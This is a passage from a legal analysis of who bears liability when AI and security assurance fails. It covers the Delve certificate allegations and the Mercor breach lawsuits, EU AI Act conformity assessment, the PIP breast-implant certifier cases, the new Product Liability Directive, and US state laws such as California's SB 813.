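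An innocent client is in a better position, but it may still need a new audit and may have to tell customers that the old report is unreliable. If it promised them a valid SOC 2 report, it could be in breach of contract even if nobody attacks its systems.

### The Mercor breach and the LiteLLM certificates

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. On 31 March 2026 it confirmed that attackers had breached its systems. ComplianceHub (2026) reports that the proposed class in one lawsuit covers more than 40,000 people, and that the stolen data allegedly included Social Security numbers, passports and video interviews. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, free software that connects applications to AI models. LiteLLM's maintainer, BerriAI, had obtained SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates through Delve.

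According to Captain Compliance, the attack on Mercor began when a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and used it to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. On 27 March the group published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. Systems that automatically installed them leaked passwords and access keys, which attackers used to get into Mercor. A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data.

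Mercor was not a Delve customer, as ComplianceHub notes, so headlines about Mercor's trust in Delve are misleading. Contractors had filed five class actions against Mercor by 7 April, and PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports at least seven by 23 April. Most of the complaints described in news reports concern Mercor's own security. In *Gill v. Mercor*, for example, the plaintiff alleges that the company did not encrypt sensitive data, require a second login factor or watch for suspicious activity. According to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*, the contractors' claims include negligence and breach of an implied contract, which they can win without mentioning any company's certificate.

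Heidi White and Kristen Beltran sued Mercor, Delve, BerriAI and ten unidentified AI companies in federal court in Texas. In their complaint, amended on 5 April, they allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports and that LiteLLM displayed certificates based on sham audits. Their figure matches the number of SOC 2 files in DeepDelver's leak, so it probably repeats DeepDelver's allegation rather than confirming it. They also point out that LiteLLM left Delve after the breach and planned to get new certificates through a competitor. That suggests BerriAI no longer wanted to be associated with Delve, but it doesn't show what a proper audit would have found.

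The plaintiffs did not name the firm that signed LiteLLM's SOC 2 report as a defendant. Delve can therefore argue that they have sued the software supplier over an auditor's opinion, while the plaintiffs will say that Delve wrote the opinion. No court appears to have decided whether Delve owed Mercor's contractors anything.

### Proving reliance

Target's banks, Mercor's contractors and the customers of Delve's clients had very different relationships to the evidence they complain about. The banks had to honour payments at Target whether or not Trustwave had approved its systems, so they could hardly claim that a clean scan had led them to deal with the retailer. The contractors gave their personal details directly to Mercor. NaTivia Esson, who brought one of the other lawsuits, says she submitted a tax form each time she took new work and trusted Mercor to protect it. She does not appear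 to have relied on a certificate held by the maker of software Mercor used.

White and Beltran could argue that Mercor relied on LiteLLM's certificates and that this reliance harmed them. They would need evidence from Mercor, such as a supplier review in which someone read the certificates before approving the software. Such a review may not exist, because developers often install free software without a purchase or a review, and LiteLLM was reportedly present in 36% of cloud environments. Mercor also has mixed reasons to help, since it would look careful if it said it had checked the certificates, but not if it said it had trusted them without reading the reports.

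A corporate customer has a much better claim if it asked a Delve client for its SOC 2 report and read it before handing over its data. It can allege misrepresentation or breach of contract against the client, but a claim against the auditor still has to pass the duty-of-care tests for outsiders. In either case, the customer should keep the copy it received and a dated note of the decision it made because of the report.

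### Proving that a proper assessment would have prevented the loss

A claimant must also show that a proper assessment would probably have prevented the loss. The LiteLLM attack shows how difficult this can be. A careful auditor might have asked how BerriAI protected its credentials for publishing new versions and reported a weakness. BerriAI would then have had to fix it in time, and the fix would have had to stop attackers who had stolen credentials through a security tool.

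If a proper audit had a 70% chance of finding the weakness, BerriAI then had an 80% chance of fixing it in time, and the fix had a 60% chance of stopping the attack, the chance of all three would be only about 34%, even though each step is more likely than not. Courts don't usually work with figures like these, but a defence lawyer will attack each step separately because the doubts add up.

Brackwater had left former employees' accounts open. Suppose an auditor, without checking, signed a statement that Brackwater had closed them all. Anyone who compared the staff list with the account list would almost certainly have noticed the open accounts, and closing them takes minutes. If the chances of finding and closing the accounts are 95% each, and there is an 80% chance that the thief had no other way in, there is about a 72% chance that a proper audit would have prevented the theft. Brackwater's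 claim would be far stronger than the contractors' because the auditor falsely approved the control that failed.

Other people's mistakes complicate the question. Target's attackers got in with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and Senate investigators found that Target had apparently failed to act on several automatic warnings, so a better scan in September might have made no difference. If Mercor had encrypted its contractors' data and limited access to it, as the Gill complaint says it should have, the poisoned software might have done the contractors little harm. More than one company can be legally responsible for the same loss, but a jury is likely to put most of the blame on the company that held the data.

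Some claimants can avoid this problem by claiming for a different loss. A customer may prove that it would not have signed with a supplier that lacked a genuine SOC 2 report, although in many courts that would not make the auditor liable for all the losses that followed. A Delve client can claim the wasted fee and the price of a proper audit without showing that any attack happened. These losses are easier to prove but usually much smaller. DeepDelver's company, for example, paid a fee of $6,000.

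### Collecting from a small vendor

A claimant with a good case still needs a defendant that can pay. Delve had raised about $35 million from investors by July 2025. If it still had all of that money and paid it to Mercor's 40,000 contractors, each would get about $880, with nothing left for Delve's own customers. Typical settlements are far smaller. ComplianceHub cites a survey of data-breach class actions from 2018 to 2021 in which most paid $1 to $5 per person, which would total $40,000 to $200,000 for a class of this size. Mercor, which investors valued at $10 billion in October 2025, could pay that without a contribution from Delve.

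Delve's clients and their customers have fewer alternatives. A client's contract probably caps its claim at a year's fees. Collecting from the audit firms may be no easier. If DeepDelver is right that the firms' American offices were little more than mailing addresses, a claimant who won in the United States might have to sue again in India to enforce the judgment.

Proving that a vendor knowingly invented its evidence is often the best way to defeat a disclaimer, but the same proof may let the vendor's insurer refuse to pay. Professional liability policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud, at least once a court has found it. A claimant suing a small vendor may therefore do better to settle while the vendor's conduct could still pass for carelessness, because the insurance money is still available.

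## Certificates required by EU law, and the liability of certifiers

Delve's customers bought certificates because their own customers asked for them. For some AI systems, the EU's AI Act will require an assessment before sale, specify who may carry it out, and require outside assessors to have liability insurance. A certifier may then be able to pay someone injured by such a system, but that person would still need a valid claim against the certifier. The best evidence on whether they would have one comes from lawsuits that women brought against the German certifier TÜV Rheinland over faulty breast implants.

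### Who assesses a high-risk AI system

The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems on matters such as training data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Before selling such a system, the provider (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements.

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. AI counts as high-risk under Annex I if it is a product that needs an outside check under those laws, or a safety component of one. Brackwater's chatbot is probably in neither group.

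*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the Act's wording as amended this year. Article 43 contains the assessment rules, and Article 44 contains the limits on certificates.

| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from | Longest certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 | Four years |
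| All other uses in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 | No certificate |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and other Annex I products | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 | Five years |

A company that sells software for rejecting job applicants needs no outside assessor. It checks its own system and paperwork, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, which indicates that the product meets EU requirements. The European Commission can later require outside assessment for such uses, but it must first consider whether notified bodies have the capacity to do it.

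For Annex I products, the product's own safety law sets the procedure. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside check by following official standards. If the product contains AI, the manufacturer can use this option only if it also follows standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

A notified body, where the Act requires one, does more than most of the testers described so far. It examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can demand the training and test data. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's own tests, it must run adequate tests itself. It then audits the provider periodically.

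The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities. Under the regulation, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without a new assessment until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a medical AI product in 2029 that nobody has assessed under the AI Act.

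### One harmonised standard and few, if any, notified bodies

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, written at the Commission's request, that companies can follow to show they comply with EU law. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption applies only once the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, so publication of the standard alone is not enough.

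Only one harmonised standard supporting the EU AI Act appears to have taken effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the two main European standards bodies, announced EN 18286 as the first standard supporting the Act. The standard covers quality management for companies that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026.

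EN 18286 covers how a company runs its development and checks, so a company can follow it and still build an inaccurate system. Following it also doesn't let a biometrics provider avoid a notified body, because avoiding one requires following standards on the system itself, for example on accuracy and data. If the duties applied today, every biometrics provider would probably need an outside assessor.

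The presumption itself may not cover a quality management standard. Article 40 attaches it to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3. The 2026 amendments mention both sections in the provision on which standards the Commission must request, but the sentence that creates the presumption still omits Section 3. The intention seems clear enough that regulators will probably accept the standard, but the point is not settled.

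Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of notified bodies under the AI Act, and the number may be zero. Member states must first name the authorities that designate these bodies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found that only nine member states had named both those authorities and their market regulators by 17 June 2026. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects designation procedures to start only in early 2027 and doubts that both the designations and the assessments of medical AI will be finished in time.

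The amendments allow bodies that already assess medical devices or other Annex I products to assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if they meet conditions on independence and expertise. These bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. The duties for those products begin six months after that date, so the temporary power mainly helps manufacturers that seek an assessment early.

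### Why the provider stays responsible

The provider remains responsible for its system after a notified body certifies it. The notified body's identification number appears next to the CE mark, so anyone can see who assessed the product, but the provider must still sign an EU declaration of conformity and keep it up to date. Under Article 47, by signing the declaration the provider "shall assume responsibility for compliance".

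The certificate can also stop being valid before it expires. A substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose, requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, even if the system keeps learning after sale. A notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed a similar expiry rule, though not as law, and it is equally hard under both to decide which changes are large enough to require a new assessment.

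The Act regulates certifiers much more closely than the voluntary market does. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and may not sell consulting that conflicts with its role. It must take out "appropriate" liability insurance unless its member state assumes the liability or does the assessment itself. The body remains fully responsible for its subcontractors' work. If DeepDelver's allegations are true, the arrangement between Delve and its auditors would have broken several of these rules.

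The Act doesn't say how much insurance is appropriate, or give injured people a right to claim on it. It also creates no general right to compensation, so the insurance only matters once a claimant has found a ground for liability in some other law.

A voluntary certificate has no comparable effect. If the maker of a hiring tool holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when the duties begin in December 2027, it must still carry out its own conformity assessment, though it could reuse some of the paperwork from the certification. A regulator need not presume anything in its favour. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office indicated in 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act.

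A voluntary certificate can have legal effect if a statute gives it one. Under the AI Act, for example, a system certified under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. Most certificates now on sale have no statutory effect, so a buyer should ask the vendor which article of which law gives its certificate legal effect.

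### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants around the world. For years it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. French inspectors discovered the switch in March 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women already had PIP implants. The company went into liquidation, and its insurance covered only harm in France, so many women sued its notified body, TÜV Rheinland.

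TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality system and design documents. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that period it never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP's founder admitted that the company had hidden the industrial silicone from the certifier.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required of a notified body.

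In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The court also accepted that notified bodies were involved in order to protect patients, but held that national law governs when a careless notified body must compensate them.

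Schmitt then lost in Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice found no breach of duty on the facts before it. Three years later, in a case brought by a health insurer that had paid for other women to have PIP implants removed, the same court held that the German rules on notified bodies could support a claim because they existed partly to protect patients. It sent the case back to a lower court.

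The French cases took a different course. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court overturned that decision in 2015. In January 2017 the Toulon court ordered the company to pay a further 20,000 women €3,000 each as provisional compensation, €60 million in total. In 2018 France's highest civil court annulled the 2015 appeal decision, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. Litigation over individual claims continued.

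The difference is partly due to legal doctrine. French law has a broad rule that anyone whose fault causes damage must compensate for it, whereas German law requires the claimant to fit the case into narrower categories, such as breach of a law that protects people like them. The courts also had to decide what a careful certifier would have noticed, including whether comparing PIP's purchases of approved gel with its output would have exposed the fraud.

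Many claimants in the data-breach cases lost because they could not prove that they had relied on the certificate. The PIP litigation helps with this problem. A patient who had never heard of TÜV Rheinland can still argue that withdrawing its approval would have kept the implants off the market, because PIP could not lawfully sell them in the EU without a notified body's approval. Someone harmed by an AI system with a voluntary certificate usually can't make that argument, because the company could have sold the system without the certificate.

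An AI provider could make a switch like PIP's by showing the certifier one model and selling another. The certifier could detect this in minutes by comparing a digital fingerprint of the approved model with one from the version customers use. *Schmitt* concerned an older law on medical devices, so it doesn't settle whether AI certifiers must make this check routinely. But a certifier that skipped the check after receiving complaints about a sudden change in the system's behaviour would have a weak defence if sued.

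Since the PIP breast implant scandal, the EU has required notified bodies to audit manufacturers of higher-risk medical devices without notice at least once every five years. The AI Act contains no such requirement of its own, though medical AI products will often fall under the medical device rules too.

TÜV Rheinland is a large company, but even a successful claim against a small certifier may pay little. If a certifier with a €5 million insurance policy and no other assets owed money to 20,000 people, each would get €250.

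### A magazine's seal of approval

An older US case, *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), concerned a voluntary seal. Zayda Hanberry bought shoes that had appeared in *Good Housekeeping* magazine with its Consumers' Guaranty Seal. The magazine had told readers that it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. Hanberry slipped on a vinyl floor and was seriously injured. She alleged that the shoes were dangerously slippery and that the publisher, Hearst, had tested them carelessly or not at all.

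A California appeals court allowed her to sue Hearst for negligent misrepresentation, although Hearst hadn't made or sold the shoes and had no contract with her. Hearst had used its reputation to encourage people to buy them, and profited from doing so. The court did not decide whether Hearst had been careless.

The court refused to make Hearst liable without proof of carelessness, although the manufacturer could be. Such strict liability would have covered a pair of shoes that was dangerous only because of a factory mishap, and the court thought that companies involved in making and supplying the shoes should bear that risk. This limit would protect an AI certifier less, because every copy of a program normally contains the same faults, which a careful test of one copy could in principle reveal.

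Hanberry's claim depended on having seen and believed the seal, whereas a PIP patient could point to a certifier's legal role in keeping unsafe products off the market. An AI vendor's "independently tested" badge is closer to the *Good Housekeeping* seal. If a household bought a chatbot product because of the badge and the product injured someone, Hanberry's case would support a claim against the company that granted the badge. It would be much less useful for a purely financial loss, like Brackwater's rebates, because Hanberry sued over a physical injury.

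### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online, so it covers guardrails. It doesn't cover information as such, so a test report isn't a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper's health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Someone injured because a tester wrote a misleading report would likewise need a different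 claim, such as negligence.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, although an insurer that has compensated one can take over the claim. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data they don't use for work. Brackwater is a company, so it could not use the directive against its guardrail vendor.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, as with many assurance products, the court must consider, among other factors, its failure to do so. That doesn't make a guardrail defective every time an attack gets through, but a vendor will find it harder to describe a failure as normal.

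The claimant must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It must also presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

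No contract term can exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person, so a clause that denies the vendor's liability or caps it at a year's fees would not affect that person's claim. A warning about what a product can't do may still matter, because it can affect the safety that people are entitled to expect. Sphyr's statement that its filter does not analyse meaning could help it in this way.

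### A faulty guardrail inside a medical app

Suppose that in 2029 a company sells an app that tells people with worrying symptoms whether to see a doctor. The app is a medical device, and a notified body has certified it. The company pays a vendor €30,000 a year for a guardrail that should block any advice to wait when the user describes an emergency. An error in an update makes the guardrail skip long messages. A woman writes a long description of her chest pain, and the app tells her to rest. She has a heart attack, and the delay in treatment costs her €300,000 in lost earnings and care.

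| Possible defendant | Her claim | Must she prove carelessness? | Her main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app's maker | Defective product | No | Proving that faster treatment would have prevented the harm |
| The guardrail's maker | Defective component | No | The same, and showing that the guardrail itself was defective |
| The notified body | Negligence or a similar claim under national law | Usually | Showing what it should have noticed |

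Her claim against the app's maker is the simplest. The company is responsible for the whole product, including software it bought from others, and the certificate is no defence because the claim doesn't depend on carelessness. The company also can't argue that the defect appeared only after sale if the defect came from an update under the company's control.

She can also sue the guardrail's maker directly, because the directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the finished product defective. The guardrail's maker would have a defence if the fault lay in the app's design or in the app maker's instructions. This defence might apply if it had supplied a general filter for offensive language that the app's maker then used to detect medical emergencies, but it doesn't apply to a coding error in a filter built to detect them. If both companies are liable,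 she can collect the full €300,000 from either.

The contract between the two companies still affects who finally bears the loss. If the app's maker pays her and then claims against the vendor under a contract capped at a year's fees, it might recover only €30,000 and bear the other €270,000. If she sues the vendor instead, and the contract contains an indemnity like Guardrails AI's, the vendor could try to recover the whole sum from the app's maker. The directive expressly allows a company that integrates software from a very small supplier to agree not to reclaim compensation from that supplier. It doesn't address whether larger vendors may get the same protection through caps and indemnities, so that will probably depend on national contract law.

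The AI Act gives the app's maker some help before anything goes wrong. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs from them to meet its duties. Most free and open-source components are exempt. The app's maker should use this agreement to secure test results and notice of every update, because vendors' standard terms don't always include them.

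The notified body is the hardest to sue. The directive applies to manufacturers, importers and certain other companies in the supply chain, but not to certifiers, so the woman would have to sue under national law, as the claimants against TÜV Rheinland did. If the notified body assessed the app properly and the error arrived in a later update, it probably did nothing wrong. Her case would be much stronger if users had already complained about skipped messages and the notified body had seen the complaints at an audit and ignored them.

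A testing firm that the guardrail's maker hired voluntarily would be in a similar position, but would lack the statutory role that helped the PIP patients. Her physical injury would help her establish that the firm owed her a duty of care, but she would still have to show that a competent test would have caught the error.

### National laws and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new product liability rules into national law. Until they do, a directive doesn't normally give one private party rights against another. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. An injured person there might therefore have to argue under the old law about whether a guardrail is a product. Delays can last years. France adopted the 1985 directive in 1998, ten years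 after the deadline.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who have to prove fault, including some who sue over AI systems outside the product rules. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

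The withdrawal makes little difference to the woman's claims against the two manufacturers, since the Product Liability Directive already gives her disclosure and presumptions. It matters more to a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool. The applicant has no physical injury, so the product rules don't help, and the provider will usually have assessed the tool itself, so there is no notified body to sue. The applicant can rely only on discrimination, data protection and general civil law, mainly against the employer.

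## Whether a buyer can use assurance as a defence

A buyer that is sued may want to show the court its vendor's assurance report, even if it can recover little from the vendor. The vendor's disclaimer doesn't directly prevent this, since the buyer isn't asking the vendor for money. EU law presumes that a system complies if it follows certain official standards. American states have been debating since 2025 whether an audit should give a similar legal benefit to a company facing a claim for harm.

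Suppose Brackwater's chatbot tells a customer that she can safely relight a boiler with a blocked flue. The fumes injure her, and she sues Brackwater for $500,000, alleging carelessness. Three months earlier, an outside firm had audited the chatbot and reported no serious problems. The audit could have any of four legal effects.

| Effect | What happens to the customer's claim |
|---|---|
| Complete defence | She loses once Brackwater proves that it had the audit, even if Brackwater was careless |
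| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that Brackwater took care until she produces evidence that it didn't |
| Evidence to weigh | The jury hears about the audit with everything else and decides how much it matters |
| None | The audit changes nothing, because the claim doesn't depend on care or because a rule keeps the audit out of court |

A presumption adds less than it seems to in a negligence case, because the customer already has to prove that Brackwater was careless. It matters most when the customer has little direct evidence and hopes the jury will infer carelessness from the accident. Presumptions also vary in strength. Under California's evidence code, some end once the other side produces enough evidence to support the opposite finding, while others last until the other side proves the opposite.

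### What courts do without a special law

American courts generally treat compliance with a standard as evidence of care but not as proof of it. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Working radio receivers would have warned the crews, but the owner pointed out that hardly any tug companies supplied radios. The federal appeals court held the owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution, so courts must in the end decide what care requires.

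Brackwater's audit would therefore count in its favour, but a jury could still find that a careful company would have done more. The audit would carry more weight if it covered safety advice and the version that customers used, and if Brackwater had fixed any problems the auditor found. Ignoring an accepted standard is evidence of carelessness, though usually not proof.

Even an excellent audit is no defence to a claim that doesn't depend on whether Brackwater took care, such as the rebate customers' claim for a broken promise. Brackwater also can't blame the chatbot. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) analyses a bill, since enacted, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

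### SB 813, from immunity to evidence

The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have made certification a near-complete defence to claims for injury or property damage. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state's attorney general would have approved private certifiers, and a defendant could have defeated such a claim by showing that the AI system had a certificate when the harm occurred. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

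This defence would have protected both the developer of a certified system and the companies that used it. In the committee's example, a fleet operator notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not have sued the operator or the developer. Brackwater would also have defeated the boiler claim if its chatbot had been certified, even if its own engineers had warned about the advice.

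The committee thought the defence would discourage companies from looking for dangers in certified systems, since they would lose protection only if someone could show intent. It also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care.

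The presumption was much weaker. It protected only developers, so Brackwater would have needed to show that it had developed the chatbot application, not just bought it. The claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Evidence of carelessness strong enough to reach a jury would probably have been strong enough to overcome the presumption too.

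By January 2026 the bill no longer contained even the presumption. Its provisions at that point, listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), concerned a state commission and the independent verification organisations (IVOs) it would designate to assess AI systems. Amendments in July, set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), added the present rule on evidence. The legislature later replaced the commission with an existing body, the Government Operations Agency.

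In a lawsuit over harm from AI, section 8898.4(b) of SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case if the auditor followed one of the standards identified under the law. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the law on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official text.

The wording leaves several practical problems for a company that wants to rely on it.

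- **The standard.** The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for IVOs, and must identify existing standards as it does so. The law doesn't make clear which of those standards will count under section 8898.4. Until the agency acts, a company will struggle to show that any audit qualifies.
- **The result.** The section refers to the fact that an audit took place, whatever it found. An injured customer could cite a bad audit as readily as Brackwater could cite a good one.
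- **The auditor's testimony.** A relevant document can still break other rules of evidence. Courts often exclude written statements by people who don't testify, so Brackwater may need the auditor as a witness. It should get the auditor's agreement to testify when it buys the audit.

Under the same section, nobody becomes liable solely for failing to meet a standard under the law, and no company has to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the law doesn't require certifiers to have liability insurance. It also doesn't stop them from disclaiming responsibility in their contracts. A California company could therefore use an audit in its defence even if the auditor has almost no liability to it.

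### The argument over SB 813

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, sponsored the bill and had told the Senate committee that it was one of the few organisations qualified to become a certifier. Supporters argued that legislation can't keep up with AI, and that independent experts could update safety standards faster. The legal benefit was meant to persuade companies to submit to voluntary checks. In 2026 another supporter, the Alliance for Secure AI, made the narrower point that there is no reliable standard for who is qualified to test advanced AI.

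Industry groups opposed the bill even when it offered their members near-immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained in 2025 that terms such as "heightened care" had no objective meaning. In 2026 it doubted that a seven-person commission could understand AI safety in every industry from health care to transport. TechNet, a trade association, preferred established standards bodies and feared that each state would develop its own incompatible version of best practice.

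The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, said that courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good safety standard. The group argued that injured people shouldn't lose their claims because a certifier's standards were poor.

The enacted clause is close to what the consumer lawyers said courts already did. The lawyers had the better argument against the original defence, which would have protected companies that ignored known dangers. But TechNet had a point when it told the Senate in January 2026 that the framework "lacks clear incentives". Even the lightest audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* would cost a developer at least $300,000. In return, SB 813 gives the developer evidence that it could probably have used without the new law.

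### Connecticut's narrower rule

Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot programme for up to five IVOs, running from October 2027 to March 2031. Fathom welcomed the law and said that companies whose AI passed would gain "evidentiary support in the event of litigation".

A company can use its verification only in a private lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, and only if the harm is one the state approved the IVO to check for. A court cannot admit it in an enforcement case by the attorney general or another state agency. The company also loses the benefit if it was reckless, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

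Verification against dangerous advice could help Brackwater defend the boiler claim, if its chatbot counts as one of the AI "models" the pilot covers. It would not help against the rebate customers, who lost money but were not hurt, because under the statute evidence of verification is admissible "solely" in injury and property cases. That restriction does not apply to an ordinary private test report, so in a negligence case about financial loss, Brackwater might be able to use its $20,000 report but not its official verification.

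Virginia's legislature considered its own system of IVOs but chose a study instead, which gives companies no legal protection. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* has a state commission study whether such a system would be feasible, and the commission's report was due by 1 November 2026, according to the policy tracker PRIA.

### Defences in Texas, Colorado and Ohio

Texas comes closer to offering a complete defence, but only against the state. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits some harmful uses of AI, and only the attorney general can enforce it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the penalty is up to $200,000 for each violation that a company can't cure. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, explains that a company may avoid liability if it discovers the violation through testing, including tests in which specialists attack the system.

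Lawyers disagree about a second part of the Texas defence, which refers to an AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Greenberg Traurig treats substantial compliance with the framework as a defence in its own right. But the passage DLA Piper quotes ends with "an internal review process", which suggests that the framework matters only if the company found the violation through its own review. That reading fits the grammar better. If it is right, a company that followed the framework but first heard of the violation from the attorney general would have no defence on this ground.

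Colorado's 2024 AI act was once the clearest example of a presumption. A company that followed the act's requirements on risk management and assessment was presumed to have taken reasonable care against discrimination. Mondaq notes that the legislature amended the act in May 2026 through SB 26-189. The new version appears to replace the duty of care with requirements for notices, explanations and human review, which would leave nothing for the presumption to apply to. Older guides that still describe the presumption may therefore be out of date.

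Ohio has protected companies from some data-breach claims since 2018. A company has a complete defence to a tort claim that its poor security caused a breach if it proves that it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The defence doesn't cover contract claims. The listed frameworks include NIST's and the ISO 27000 series, but not SOC 2.

Brackwater might try this defence against customers whose records a thief copied through a former employee's account. Its compliance software had reported that all former employees' accounts were closed. The customers would answer that Brackwater's written programme required it to close those accounts and that it had left this one open. The software's report would help Brackwater explain the mistake, but the defence depends on the security programme Brackwater actually ran.

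| Law | What the company needs | Effect | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | An audit to a standard identified under the law | Evidence to weigh | Claims that AI caused harm |
| Connecticut pilot | Verification by a state-approved IVO | Evidence to weigh, within the approved scope | Private claims for injury or property damage |
| Virginia study | Not applicable | None | Nowhere |
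| Texas AI law | Discovery of the violation through testing or a qualifying internal review | Complete defence | Cases by the attorney general |
| Colorado act, as amended | Not applicable | Apparently none | Nowhere |
| Ohio data law | A security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework | Complete defence | Tort claims after a data breach |

The complete defences in Texas and Ohio depend on what the company did, and a vendor's certificate alone is not enough for either. A good outside test can still help a company qualify, in Texas by uncovering the violation and in Ohio by showing that the security programme worked.

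### New York City's bias audits

Some laws require the buyer to obtain an audit and still hold the buyer responsible for the system. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may not use certain hiring or promotion software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. A software vendor can commission the audit, but an employer that uses the software without one breaks the law.

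The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 60% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is 42/60, or 0.70. The law sets no minimum, so the employer can publish that figure and keep using the software. But US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a possible sign of discrimination, and the law doesn't limit candidates' right to sue. The published ratio may therefore give a rejected woman the evidence she needs to start a discrimination claim, even if the employer has complied with the audit law.

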